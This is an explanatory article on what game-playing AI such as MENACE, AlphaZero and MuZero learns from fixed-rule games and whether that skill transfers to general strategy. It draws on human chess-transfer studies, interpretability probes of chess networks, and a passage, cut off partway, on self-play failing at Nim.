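# What game-playing AI learns inside games with fixed rules, and whether it carries over to strategy in general

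## Fully specified games, self-play and what transfer means

Game-playing AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that play games such as chess, Go and noughts and crosses. Early programs relied largely on rules of thumb that people wrote. Many of the strongest recent programs learn by playing against themselves, and such programs have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and Stratego (a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces).

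In all of these games, people settled the rules and defined winning before the program started playing. In business, diplomacy and war, which people often describe as games, the participants may not know all the rules and may disagree about what counts as winning. It is an open question how far skill in a game with fixed rules carries over to such situations, and the answer depends a good deal on what "carries over" means.

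### The parts of a fully specified game

A fully specified game, or closed game, is one whose rules fix six things before play begins. Noughts and crosses is small enough to illustrate all six.

| Part | What the rules fix | In noughts and crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Who takes part | Two: Nought and Cross |
| States | Every situation that can arise, including the first | Nine squares, each empty or marked, and whose turn it is |
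| Moves | What a player may do in each state | Put one's own mark in an empty square |
| Transition rule | The state that follows each move | The square takes the mark and the turn passes |
| Ending | When play stops | Three matching marks in a line, or no empty square |
| Payoff | What each player receives at the end | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss |

This game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A fully specified game can still involve luck or hidden information. In Stratego, players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces, but the rules specify exactly what each player can see.

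A computer can store the entire description. The *IJCAI09 Tutorial* (2009), which covers programs that play games from written rules, includes a complete formal description of noughts and crosses built from much the same parts. Its chess example awards White 100 points for checkmate and 50 for stalemate. Anything outside the description, such as knocking over the board, is not part of the game.

### Learning from wins and losses

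Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns more of a numerical reward becomes more likely. It needs little machinery. Donald Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963) described MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learned noughts and crosses. It had 287 boxes, one for each essentially different position that the opening player can face, and each colour of bead stood for a square. To make a move, the operator found the box for the current position, shook it, and played the square whose bead rolled to the front.

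The beads define a policy, a rule that gives each available move a probability in a given situation. The opening box held four beads each for corner, edge and centre, so each of these moves began with a probability of one third. Every other square is equivalent to one of these when the board is rotated.

Suppose MENACE opens in the centre and its opponent replies on the top edge. MENACE takes the top-left corner, which threatens to complete a diagonal, so the opponent blocks at bottom right. MENACE then takes the bottom-left corner, which threatens both the left column and the other diagonal. The opponent can block only one, so MENACE wins with its fourth mark.

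Under Michie's rules for the machine's first tournament, a win added three beads of the chosen colour to every box used in the game. The centre now has seven of the 15 beads in the opening box, so its probability has risen from 33% to 47%. The box for the last move began with one bead for each of the three empty squares. The winning square now has four of the six beads, so its probability has doubled to 67%. A draw would have added one bead to each box, and a loss would have removed the bead that MENACE had just played.

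Late moves change fastest because Michie put fewer beads in the later boxes. He reasoned that the most recent choices probably contributed most to the result, though this is only a rough guide. MENACE receives one result per game and no feedback on individual moves, so when it loses, a sound opening move loses a bead along with the blunder that followed. It takes many games to tell the good move from the bad one.

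Michie also simulated the machine on a Pegasus 2 computer. The program stored each probability *p* as odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplied the odds of the chosen moves after each game. For example, a move with a probability of 2/5 has odds of 2:3. A win with a multiplier of 2 raises the odds to 4:3 and the probability to 4/7.

Most modern systems also learn a value function, an estimate of how well a situation will turn out for the player. The position with two threats is worth +1 to a competent Nought, even though the game is not over. A program that has learned this can judge a move without playing to the end. It can also use the estimate in tree search, looking ahead through possible sequences of moves before choosing a move. MENACE had no value function. Michie's revised program took a small step towards one by keeping a running average of past results and judging each new result against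 it, so a draw counted as a reward after a run of defeats and as a punishment after a run of wins.

In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe self-play as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. Michie's early computer program did something similar. It played both sides, at about one game a second, and when both sides were learning they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games. It needed no expert opponent or record of expert games.

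However, the opponent determines which positions the learner meets. Michie noted that learning against random play is far slower than learning against an expert or a stereotyped player, because a predictable opponent leads the game through only part of the tree of possible moves. A learner trained against a predictable opponent therefore gets no practice in the rest of the tree. Neither of Michie's two trial runs with Nought learning against a random Cross reached infallible play. He attributed this to setting the reinforcements too strong, so that early results changed the program's play too much and later games never fully corrected it.

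No collection of boxes would be large enough for chess or Go. Programs for those games use a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns a position into move probabilities and an estimate of how good the position is. The network can respond to positions that were not in its training, which a matchbox cannot do.

### What the designers supply

Michie's program had four advantages that most programs that learn board games by self-play also have. It had a perfect simulator, because the code that updated the board was the game. It had unlimited retries, and a lost game took about a second of computing. Its score was unambiguous. It chose each move from a closed list of at most nine.

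A company negotiating with a supplier, by contrast, cannot restart the talks if they go badly, and it may misunderstand the supplier. The supplier may do something nobody had listed as an option, such as selling itself to a competitor. Afterwards, the company's directors may disagree about whether they got a good deal.

Even in noughts and crosses, the rules don't determine how training should score a draw. Michie treated a draw as a good result in MENACE's first tournament and later rated it at zero. The outer objective is the reward or score used to judge a system in training, and the designers set it. The learned goal is what the trained system's behaviour is actually directed towards, which may differ from the outer objective.

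### Small worlds and large worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) faced a related problem in *The Foundations of Statistics*, which presents his theory of rational choice under uncertainty. In the theory, a person lists the possible states of the world, and an act attaches a consequence to each state. His example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so the three acts have six consequences in total, and the cook can consider them all.

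Savage asked what would happen if a person applied the principle "Look before you leap" to everything. They would have to choose a single plan for the rest of their life, with every contingency covered, which he called "utterly ridiculous". The opposing proverb is that you can cross that bridge when you come to it. Savage took this to mean cutting out a problem small enough to look through completely, which he called a small world. He called the whole it comes from the "grand world", though later writing also uses the term large world. *Making decisions in large worlds* calls a world small if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and large if some bridges cannot be crossed before one comes to them.

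A small world leaves out part of the grand world, so a consequence that is fixed in the small world is really an act with uncertain results in the grand one. Savage gave the example of a man called Jones, who must choose between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The convertible's fragility is worth putting up with only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he would buy no car at all if he expected illness in the family to cause a financial emergency. This problem doesn't arise for a program playing noughts and crosses, because the +1 it receives for winning doesn't depend on anything that happens after the game.

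Chess fits the distinction awkwardly. Savage observed that even chess is beyond human power to plan completely in advance, although its states and moves are about as restricted as they could reasonably be. A decision can therefore be out of reach either because there are too many possibilities to examine or because nobody has specified what the possibilities are. Learning and search have been very successful at handling the number of possibilities in chess and Go, but they don't solve the second problem, because self-play requires a game that has already been specified.

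Savage could not give general criteria for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might rest on judgement and experience. How strictly he meant to confine his theory to small worlds is open to interpretation. Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) emphasises that Savage called using the theory outside a small world preposterous, and objects that modern Bayesians, who represent uncertainty by probabilities, treat it as the rational way to make every choice. Savage himself wrote, more mildly, that looking before leaping is preposterous "if carried to extremes", and defended it as the proper subject of study because people handle real problems by finding small worlds in which it works.

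### Abilities that make up general strategic reasoning

General strategic reasoning means pursuing aims in unfamiliar situations, where the player must work out the rules, the other parties' aims or its own goal. This is too broad to test in one go. It does break down into abilities that researchers can examine separately, each of which takes away something that an ordinary closed game provides:

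- Coping with unfamiliar opponents. The rules stay the same, but the opponent plays in a way that never came up in training.
- Dealing with several parties. If a third player joins on a larger board, two of them can combine to block the leader, and each has to consider whether the other will keep to the arrangement.
- Learning new rules. Suppose that a line of three now loses. General game playing is a field that tests this ability by giving programs the rules of arbitrary games in a standard language, which, as Schiffel and Thielscher (2014) recount, first appeared at a competition of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. Those rules include the winning condition, so the program does not have to discover it.
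- Finding out the goal. The player can see the board and make marks, but has to infer from what happens which results count as success.
- Choosing or revising the goal. A parent playing noughts and crosses with a small child may decide to lose, and later decide that the child is old enough for a proper game. The rules do not cover either decision.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Choosing a goal is also especially hard to test, because a tester who scores the result reintroduces a fixed objective.

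### Three kinds of transfer

Transfer is improvement on one task that comes from training on another. Writers on game-playing AI use the word for the reuse of an algorithm, a trained network or a habit of reasoning, and each kind of reuse needs different evidence.

Reusing the algorithm means applying the same training procedure to a new task and starting from scratch. Michie's bead rule would work for many other small games, given a fresh set of boxes. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, with separate training for each. This is good evidence that the method is general, but nothing learned in one game helped with the other.

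Reusing the trained network means starting the new task with its adjusted numbers. For MENACE, this would mean keeping the beads in their boxes. The beads would be useless on a board of sixteen squares, because no box would match any position. If the rules changed so that a line of three loses, the beads would do harm, because they would make the losing moves more likely. A fair test compares the trained network with an untrained one that gets the same practice on the new task.

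A habit of reasoning is more abstract. Someone who has learned at noughts and crosses to look for a move that makes two threats at once can use the idea in chess, where a single piece can attack two others. MENACE may learn to make such moves reliably, but its beads hold no general idea of a double threat that could be used in another game. In an AI system, any such habit would have to be stored in the network, so testing for it also means reusing the network. Convincing evidence would be improvement on tasks that share no boards, pieces or moves with the training game.

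### Does learning chess help people with anything else?

Psychologists have studied the same question in people. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, between closely related domains, from far transfer, between loosely related ones. Getting better at geometry by studying algebra is near transfer. Far transfer would be getting better at Chinese by studying algebra, or at school mathematics by playing chess.

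*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players have higher cognitive ability than non-players, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). This may only mean that people with high ability are more likely to take up chess and stay with it. *Chess classes and executive function skills in 5–6 years old children* (Yakushina, Chichinina and Dolgikh, 2025) also leaves the cause unclear. It compared 44 children in chess classes with 44 others and found better visuospatial working memory among the chess players, but it compared them at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether the better memory came before or after the classes.

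A better test is to teach chess to one group of children and not to another. Sala and Gobet (2016) pooled 24 such studies, with 2,788 young people in the chess groups and 2,433 in the control groups. The benefit was 0.34 standard deviations overall, 0.38 for mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.53), 0.33 for general cognitive skills (0.13 to 0.53) and 0.25 for literacy (0.13 to 0.37).

Those figures are less encouraging once the control groups are taken into account. A passive control group carries on with ordinary lessons, while an active one takes up another new activity, so it gets the same novelty, attention and enthusiastic instructors. Only one of the chess studies had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10. Music and memory training had enough studies to compare the two kinds of control properly. Sala and Gobet report that the effect of music lessons was 0.25 against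 passive controls and 0.03 against active ones. For memory training, the effects were 0.18 and 0.05.

Gobet and Sala also give results from a later reanalysis, which used one method for every type of training and counted only far transfer. The effect of chess was 0.13 across nine samples with either type of control group. With active controls only, it was 0.01 across three samples. The second figure is also corrected for publication bias (positive results are more likely to be published), so the change of control group does not explain the whole drop. Three samples is also very few, as Gobet and Sala acknowledge.

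Direct experiments gave similar results. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, compared 233 Italian schoolchildren who took 25 hours of chess lessons, 25 hours of draughts lessons or kept to their normal timetable. On a six-question mathematics test, after adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64, the draughts group 1.75 and the normal classes 1.83. The differences were not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 52 children, Go replaced draughts, and the games took up 15 hours of mathematics and science lessons. The chess group again did not do significantly better than either of the other groups.

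Sala and Gobet also describe a much larger English trial, in which 1,965 pupils received 25 to 30 hours of chess lessons and 1,900 did not. Public examinations a year after the lessons ended showed no difference between the groups in mathematics, science or literacy. The trial had only a passive control group, which should have favoured chess if anything. But a temporary gain may have faded before the examinations. *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* reports that, across studies, chess lessons are associated with better mathematics in the short term but not in the long term.

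Teachers can also point out the connections between chess and mathematics themselves. *Can Chess Improve Math Skills?*, a trial presented in April 2026, randomly assigned 42 classrooms in four American schools to chess or control groups. The chess classes had 32 weekly lessons that explicitly linked chess to patterns, geometry and graphing. The overall effects fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06 to .08), but fourth-grade pupils made significant gains in graphing and patterns. Since the lessons taught some mathematics along with the chess, these gains are weak evidence that chess alone would have helped.

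The same precaution applies to machines. If a language model improves at mathematics after training on a game, extra training of any kind may have had the same effect. A proper control would be a second copy of the model given the same amount of training on something else.

One explanation for the human results is that expertise consists largely of specific knowledge. Sala and Gobet note that strong chess players recognise tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces, and that these are of little use away from the board. The school trials cannot confirm this for masters, because they gave children at most a few dozen hours of lessons, and years of serious play might have effects that short courses do not.

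## AlphaZero: learning chess and Go from the rules alone

AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours and became stronger than Stockfish, the previous year's champion chess program. It started with random moves and learned from no human games. The same method also produced very strong players of Go and of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

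AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found good rules of thumb for Go, so AlphaGo first learned from databases of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by self-play alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then introduced AlphaZero, which dropped the parts of AlphaGo Zero that only suited Go. For example, AlphaGo Zero relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position makes no difference to the game, which isn't true of chess because pawns only move forwards.

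### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position *s* and gives two outputs:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

Here **p**, the policy, gives a list of probabilities, one for each move, and *v*, the value function, estimates the result of the game as a number between −1 and +1. A single network computes both.

The search, known as Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations. It runs as a series of simulations, each with three steps:

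1. The program starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
2. The network evaluates the new position, which gives a value and a probability for each move from there.
3. The program carries the value back along the path. For each move on the path it updates the number of visits and the average value of those visits.

The difficult part is deciding which moves to follow in step 1. A search that always followed the move with the best average so far would never discover that a neglected move was better. A search that treated all moves equally would spend most of its time on blunders. AlphaZero's search favours moves that have a high average value, a high probability from the network and few visits. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned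 Model*, give the formula in full, with the constants that AlphaZero used for board games. In each position, the search follows the move *a* with the highest score:

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *C* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average value of move *a*, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, *N*(*a*) is its number of visits, and *N* is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. *C* equals 1.25 + ln((*N* + 19,653) / 19,652), which stays close to 1.25 in a search of a few hundred simulations.

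Suppose that there are three legal moves and the search has made 100 visits. Then √*N* is 10 and *C* is 1.255.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.19 | **0.69** |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The bonus for move B is 1.255 × 0.30 × 10 / 20, or 0.19. This gives B the highest total, so it gets the next simulation, although A has a better average and C has a bigger bonus. Each visit to B increases the denominator and reduces B's bonus. If its average stays at 0.50, B gets seven simulations in a row before A has the highest total again.

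In a match, AlphaZero plays the move its search visited most often. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average value, which might be based on only one or two lucky visits.

### How the search trains the network

In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. If the averages in the example held steady, those simulations would split roughly 660, 130 and 10 among the three moves. Dividing by 800 gives search probabilities, written *π*, of 0.825, 0.1625 and 0.0125. The network, which had started with 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, was then trained to match *π*. During self-play, AlphaZero also picked its moves at random according to *π*, so that the games varied.

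When the game ends, the rules give a result *z* of +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*) + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is the policy error, which is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The last is a small penalty on large values of *θ*, the network's adjustable numbers, and *c* sets the strength of that penalty.

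Suppose the network gave the example position a value of 0.1 and the player went on to win. The value error is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The policy error is 0.65, and 0.51 of that would remain even if the network copied the search perfectly.

The new network then guides the next games, and the cycle repeats. A search guided by the network usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network can improve by learning to copy the search. Michie's matchbox machine, MENACE, learned only from the final result of each game. AlphaZero's value estimate still depends on the final result, but the search gives its policy a separate target for every move.

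This training relies heavily on the rules. As Silver and colleagues explain, AlphaZero uses them in its search to work out the position after each move, to recognise the end of the game and to score it. The designers also used the rules to lay out the network's inputs and outputs. They supplied a maximum length for each game and the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much random noise the search uses to explore.

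### Match results

DeepMind tested the trained programs in 2017 in three matches of 100 games, with one minute for each move.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

The journal version of the paper, which *Science* published in 2018, reported a longer chess match of 1,000 games. AlphaZero won 155 of them and lost six.

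The Go result is less impressive than it looks, because AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for far longer. The chess and shogi results are more informative, because Stockfish and Elmo represented decades of work on programs for a single game. Stockfish judged positions by human-designed features, such as king safety and pawn structure, and examined about 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 a second but made up for this by looking mainly at promising moves. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to be both general and strong.

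AlphaZero's few hours of training involved a great deal of computing. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks.

### MuZero: learning the moves but not the goal

To search ahead, a program must work out what each move leads to. AlphaZero does this using the rules, while MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns to do it from experience.

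MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns what the program observes, such as a Go board or a video game screen, into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a possible move, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward. The third gives move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The search can then run entirely on internal states.

MuZero's network is trained only to predict the policy, value and reward accurately, so its internal state does not need to describe the board and can leave out anything that doesn't affect those predictions. MuZero also doesn't use the rules inside its search. It can search past the end of a game or consider an illegal move, and it has to learn from experience that neither is useful.

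MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best program on 42 of them. Planning helped less in Atari than in Go. The trained program kept improving at Go with searches up to a hundred times longer than those it had trained on, but its improvement in Atari levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this is because the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

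The claim that MuZero played "without any knowledge of the game rules" therefore needs some qualification. The real game still determined which moves were legal at the start of each search and when play was over. It also supplied the reward, and part of MuZero's training was to predict that reward. MuZero learned for itself how moves change the game, but not what counted as winning. The 2019 version also assumed that each move has a single outcome, and it did not deal with games of hidden information such as poker.

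### Human chess concepts in the network

A program can play well without having learned anything a chess player would recognise, so McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took more complicated ones from Stockfish, including scores for king safety and for mobility (how freely the pieces can move).

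They mainly used probes, simple formulas fitted to predict the concept from the network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Each layer had 16,384 activations, and the method pushed each probe to use only a few, which made it harder for the probe to compute the concept itself. The researchers trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. They repeated this for each layer and at many stages of the network's training.

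They also ran two controls. They trained one set of probes to predict the concepts directly from the board, which shows how much the network's own computation adds. They trained another set to predict random numbers, to check that the method did not find patterns where there were none.

Many concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. By 64,000 steps, probes from the tenth layer onwards accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, especially in later layers, so the network's calculations seem to include the opponent's next move even without a search. Some concepts were easiest to detect in the early layers and became harder to detect in later ones, perhaps because the network had already used them. Probes did not detect some other concepts at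 any stage, particularly ones about pawns.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from the concepts. The number and type of pieces mattered from about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. After 128,000 steps, the network's piece values were close to those in chess books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions from sample games before he saw these results. He thought that the version at 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

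AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of humans. The earliest recorded players nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and later players branched out. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and gradually favored fewer of them. Its preferences also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, two of four runs strongly preferred one reply for Black and the other two preferred another. Chess theory regards the two replies as about equally good.

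A successful probe shows only that the network contains the information in a form that a simple formula can read. The probe may have found something that usually accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues found a related problem when they examined the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score. In all 12 that were too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such captures to its search, while AlphaZero's network appears to take them into account immediately. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the network may store the concept in a more complicated form. Above all, probes cannot show whether the network uses the information when it chooses a move.

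### Testing whether a program uses its concepts

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) examined this question in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain. They studied an AlphaZero-style program on a nine-by-nine board and chose nine concepts that Hex players teach to beginners. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other and still connect the pieces.

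Researchers used probes to test whether the network encoded each concept. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. To test whether the program used a concept, they built 100 boards on which it had to apply the concept or lose. On a bridge board, for instance, the opponent attacks one of the two cells and the program must reply in the other.

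By the end of training, the program could use all the concepts that help connect pieces. The full program with search began passing the tests before the network's policy did. This fits the account of training above, in which the search finds good moves and the network learns to copy them.

Lovering and colleagues note that passing their tests does not prove that the program has the concept. On every board they used, the opponent was about to complete a winning chain, so a general habit of blocking such chains could explain some of the successes. They also did not test whether failing to recognise a bridge on a particular board led to a mistake on that board. To test that, researchers need to change something inside the network and see whether the move changes.

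### Looking ahead without a search

Researchers have done this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's method. Its network is a transformer, the type used in language models, with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and asked whether the network itself considers future moves.

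The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network had only learned that such knight moves tend to be good, h4 should have little influence on its first move.

The researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the altered version into the original. When they copied a middle layer's activations for the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example), the correct first move became much less likely. The average effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Copying the activations for most other squares had a much smaller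 effect.

They also found a part of the network that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. Setting a single number in that part to zero greatly reduced the probability of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also identify the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

This is stronger evidence than probing alone, because interfering with the information about the future move changed the network's choice. The evidence comes from difficult puzzles that the network solves, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How it does this varies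 a good deal between positions.

### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

The network can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final layer did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, otherwise using much the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues. About 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead of the winning move.

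The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. The researchers suspected that a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games, had overridden the answer. To test this, they shifted the network's activations so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved, so caution is sometimes useful.

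To check whether a badly chosen training target had caused these mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles. The search visited the correct move most often in 99.4% of them. Training would therefore have rewarded the winning move in these positions, but they probably never came up. The training target was right, but the network still learned a preference that conflicted with it in unusual positions. The full program usually corrects these mistakes with enough search. The experiments with altered activations covered only one network, and the researchers don't know exactly how it represents this preference.

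*Chessformer* (2026) examines Maia-3, a network that learns to predict human chess moves. Many of the network's internal features correspond to forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and pins (attacks on a piece that cannot safely move), and respond most strongly on the squares involved. Human ideas are less surprising in Maia-3 than in AlphaZero, because Maia-3 learns from people.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

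Probes for known concepts can find only concepts that people already know. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, which *PNAS* published in 2025, extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network without naming them in advance. They kept only concepts that were teachable, meaning that another AI system could learn them, and new, which they judged by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones.

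Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, along with some lines of play from AlphaZero's search. All four did better afterwards than they had at the start.

This suggests that AlphaZero has learned things about chess that experts did not know but can learn. However, only four players took part, and their scores were compared with their own earlier ones, so practice with this type of position may explain part of the improvement. The study also tested these ideas only in chess, so it does not show whether they help with anything else.

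### What happens when the rules change

Changing the rules slightly is a simpler test of how far AlphaZero's knowledge carries over. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used the program to explore nine variants of chess. All keep the usual board, pieces and starting position. One forbids castling, the combined move of king and rook that protects the king. Another makes stalemate a win instead of a draw. In "torpedo" chess, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board.

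The program needed no special adjustments for any of the variants, and its games provided useful information about each one, such as the advantage of moving first. With a minute for each move, White scored an average of 50.8% in ordinary chess and 54.0% in torpedo chess. The variants had no expert players or rival programs to compare it with, so the researchers relied partly on Kramnik's judgement that the standard of play was high.

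Tomašev and colleagues trained a new network from scratch for every chess variant, including those that banned castling or made stalemate a win, with the same settings and a million training steps each time. A human grandmaster told about the new stalemate rule would keep almost everything they knew and reconsider certain endgames.

If the old network played under the new stalemate rule, the search would score stalemate correctly whenever it reached one, because it takes the result from the rules. But the network would probably still rate positions that lead to stalemate as likely draws, so the program would undervalue them until its search reached the stalemate. In the variant where pawns can move sideways, the old network would probably give the sideways moves very low probabilities, so the search would rarely try them.

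An AlphaZero network built for one game cannot be used directly for another because the inputs and outputs differ in size. The chess network takes 119 grids of 8×8 squares as input and chooses among 4,672 possible moves, while the shogi network takes 362 grids of 9×9 squares and chooses among 11,259. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a separate network for each game, although they kept every setting the same except the amount of exploration noise.

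The evidence that the algorithm can be reused is therefore very strong. The algorithm has worked in three classic board games, nine variants of chess and, with MuZero's changes, dozens of video games. DeepMind later adapted it to mathematics in AlphaTensor and AlphaProof. Each new game had its own rules and score, and the program could practise it millions of times.

These studies provide almost no evidence for reusing a trained network under different rules, though a network trained on ordinary chess might well learn the stalemate variant faster than an untrained one. Tomašev and colleagues had no need to test this, because they wanted to compare sets of rules and training a new network for each variant treated them all equally.

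## Nim: a simple solved game that self-play fails to learn

AlphaZero's method has worked in many games, but not in every game with fixed rules. One exception is Nim, a children's game with a winning strategy that needs only simple arithmetic. Programs that use the method can learn a good deal about small Nim boards, but on a board with just seven heaps of counters they learn almost nothing about which moves win.

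### How to win at Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position. Chess is not impartial, because each player can move only their own pieces.

Charles Bouton published the complete solution in 1901. The player writes the size of each heap in binary, which builds numbers out of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds each column without carrying. Each column gives 1 if it has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. This operation is called XOR, and its result is the nim-sum. The winning strategy is to leave the opponent a nim-sum of zero after every move.

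Here is the calculation for a board with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13.

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Nim-sum** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

Every column has an odd number of ones, so the nim-sum is 1111 in binary, or 15. To bring it to zero, the first player has to flip all four digits of a single heap. The player can do this by reducing 9 (1001) to 6 (0110), 11 to 4, or 13 to 2. Flipping the digits of any other heap would make it larger, which the rules don't allow, so only three of the 49 possible opening moves win.

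The strategy works because each move changes only one heap. If the nim-sum is zero, any move changes at least one binary digit of that heap's size, which makes the nim-sum nonzero. If the nim-sum is not zero, some move makes it zero. An empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps leaving zero eventually takes the last counter.

### Results with five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis (2022) built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim. Their paper, *Impartial Games*, appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026. The program's network was an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory. The input was a row of symbols, with 1 for each counter on the board, 0 for each counter already taken and −1 between heaps.

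The researchers trained the program on three boards. The first had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the second added a heap of 11, and the third added another of 13. The search ran 50 simulations per move on the first board, 60 on the second and 100 on the third. Because Nim is solved, the researchers could check the network's outputs against the right answers.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy in choosing moves | Accuracy in judging who is winning |
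|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | Well above chance | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Lower | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | Close to chance | About 50% |

A network that rated every position on the five-heap board as a win would also score 90%, because 3,456 of the 3,840 positions are wins for the player whose turn it is. The accuracy of the trained network's moves is better evidence that it had learned something.

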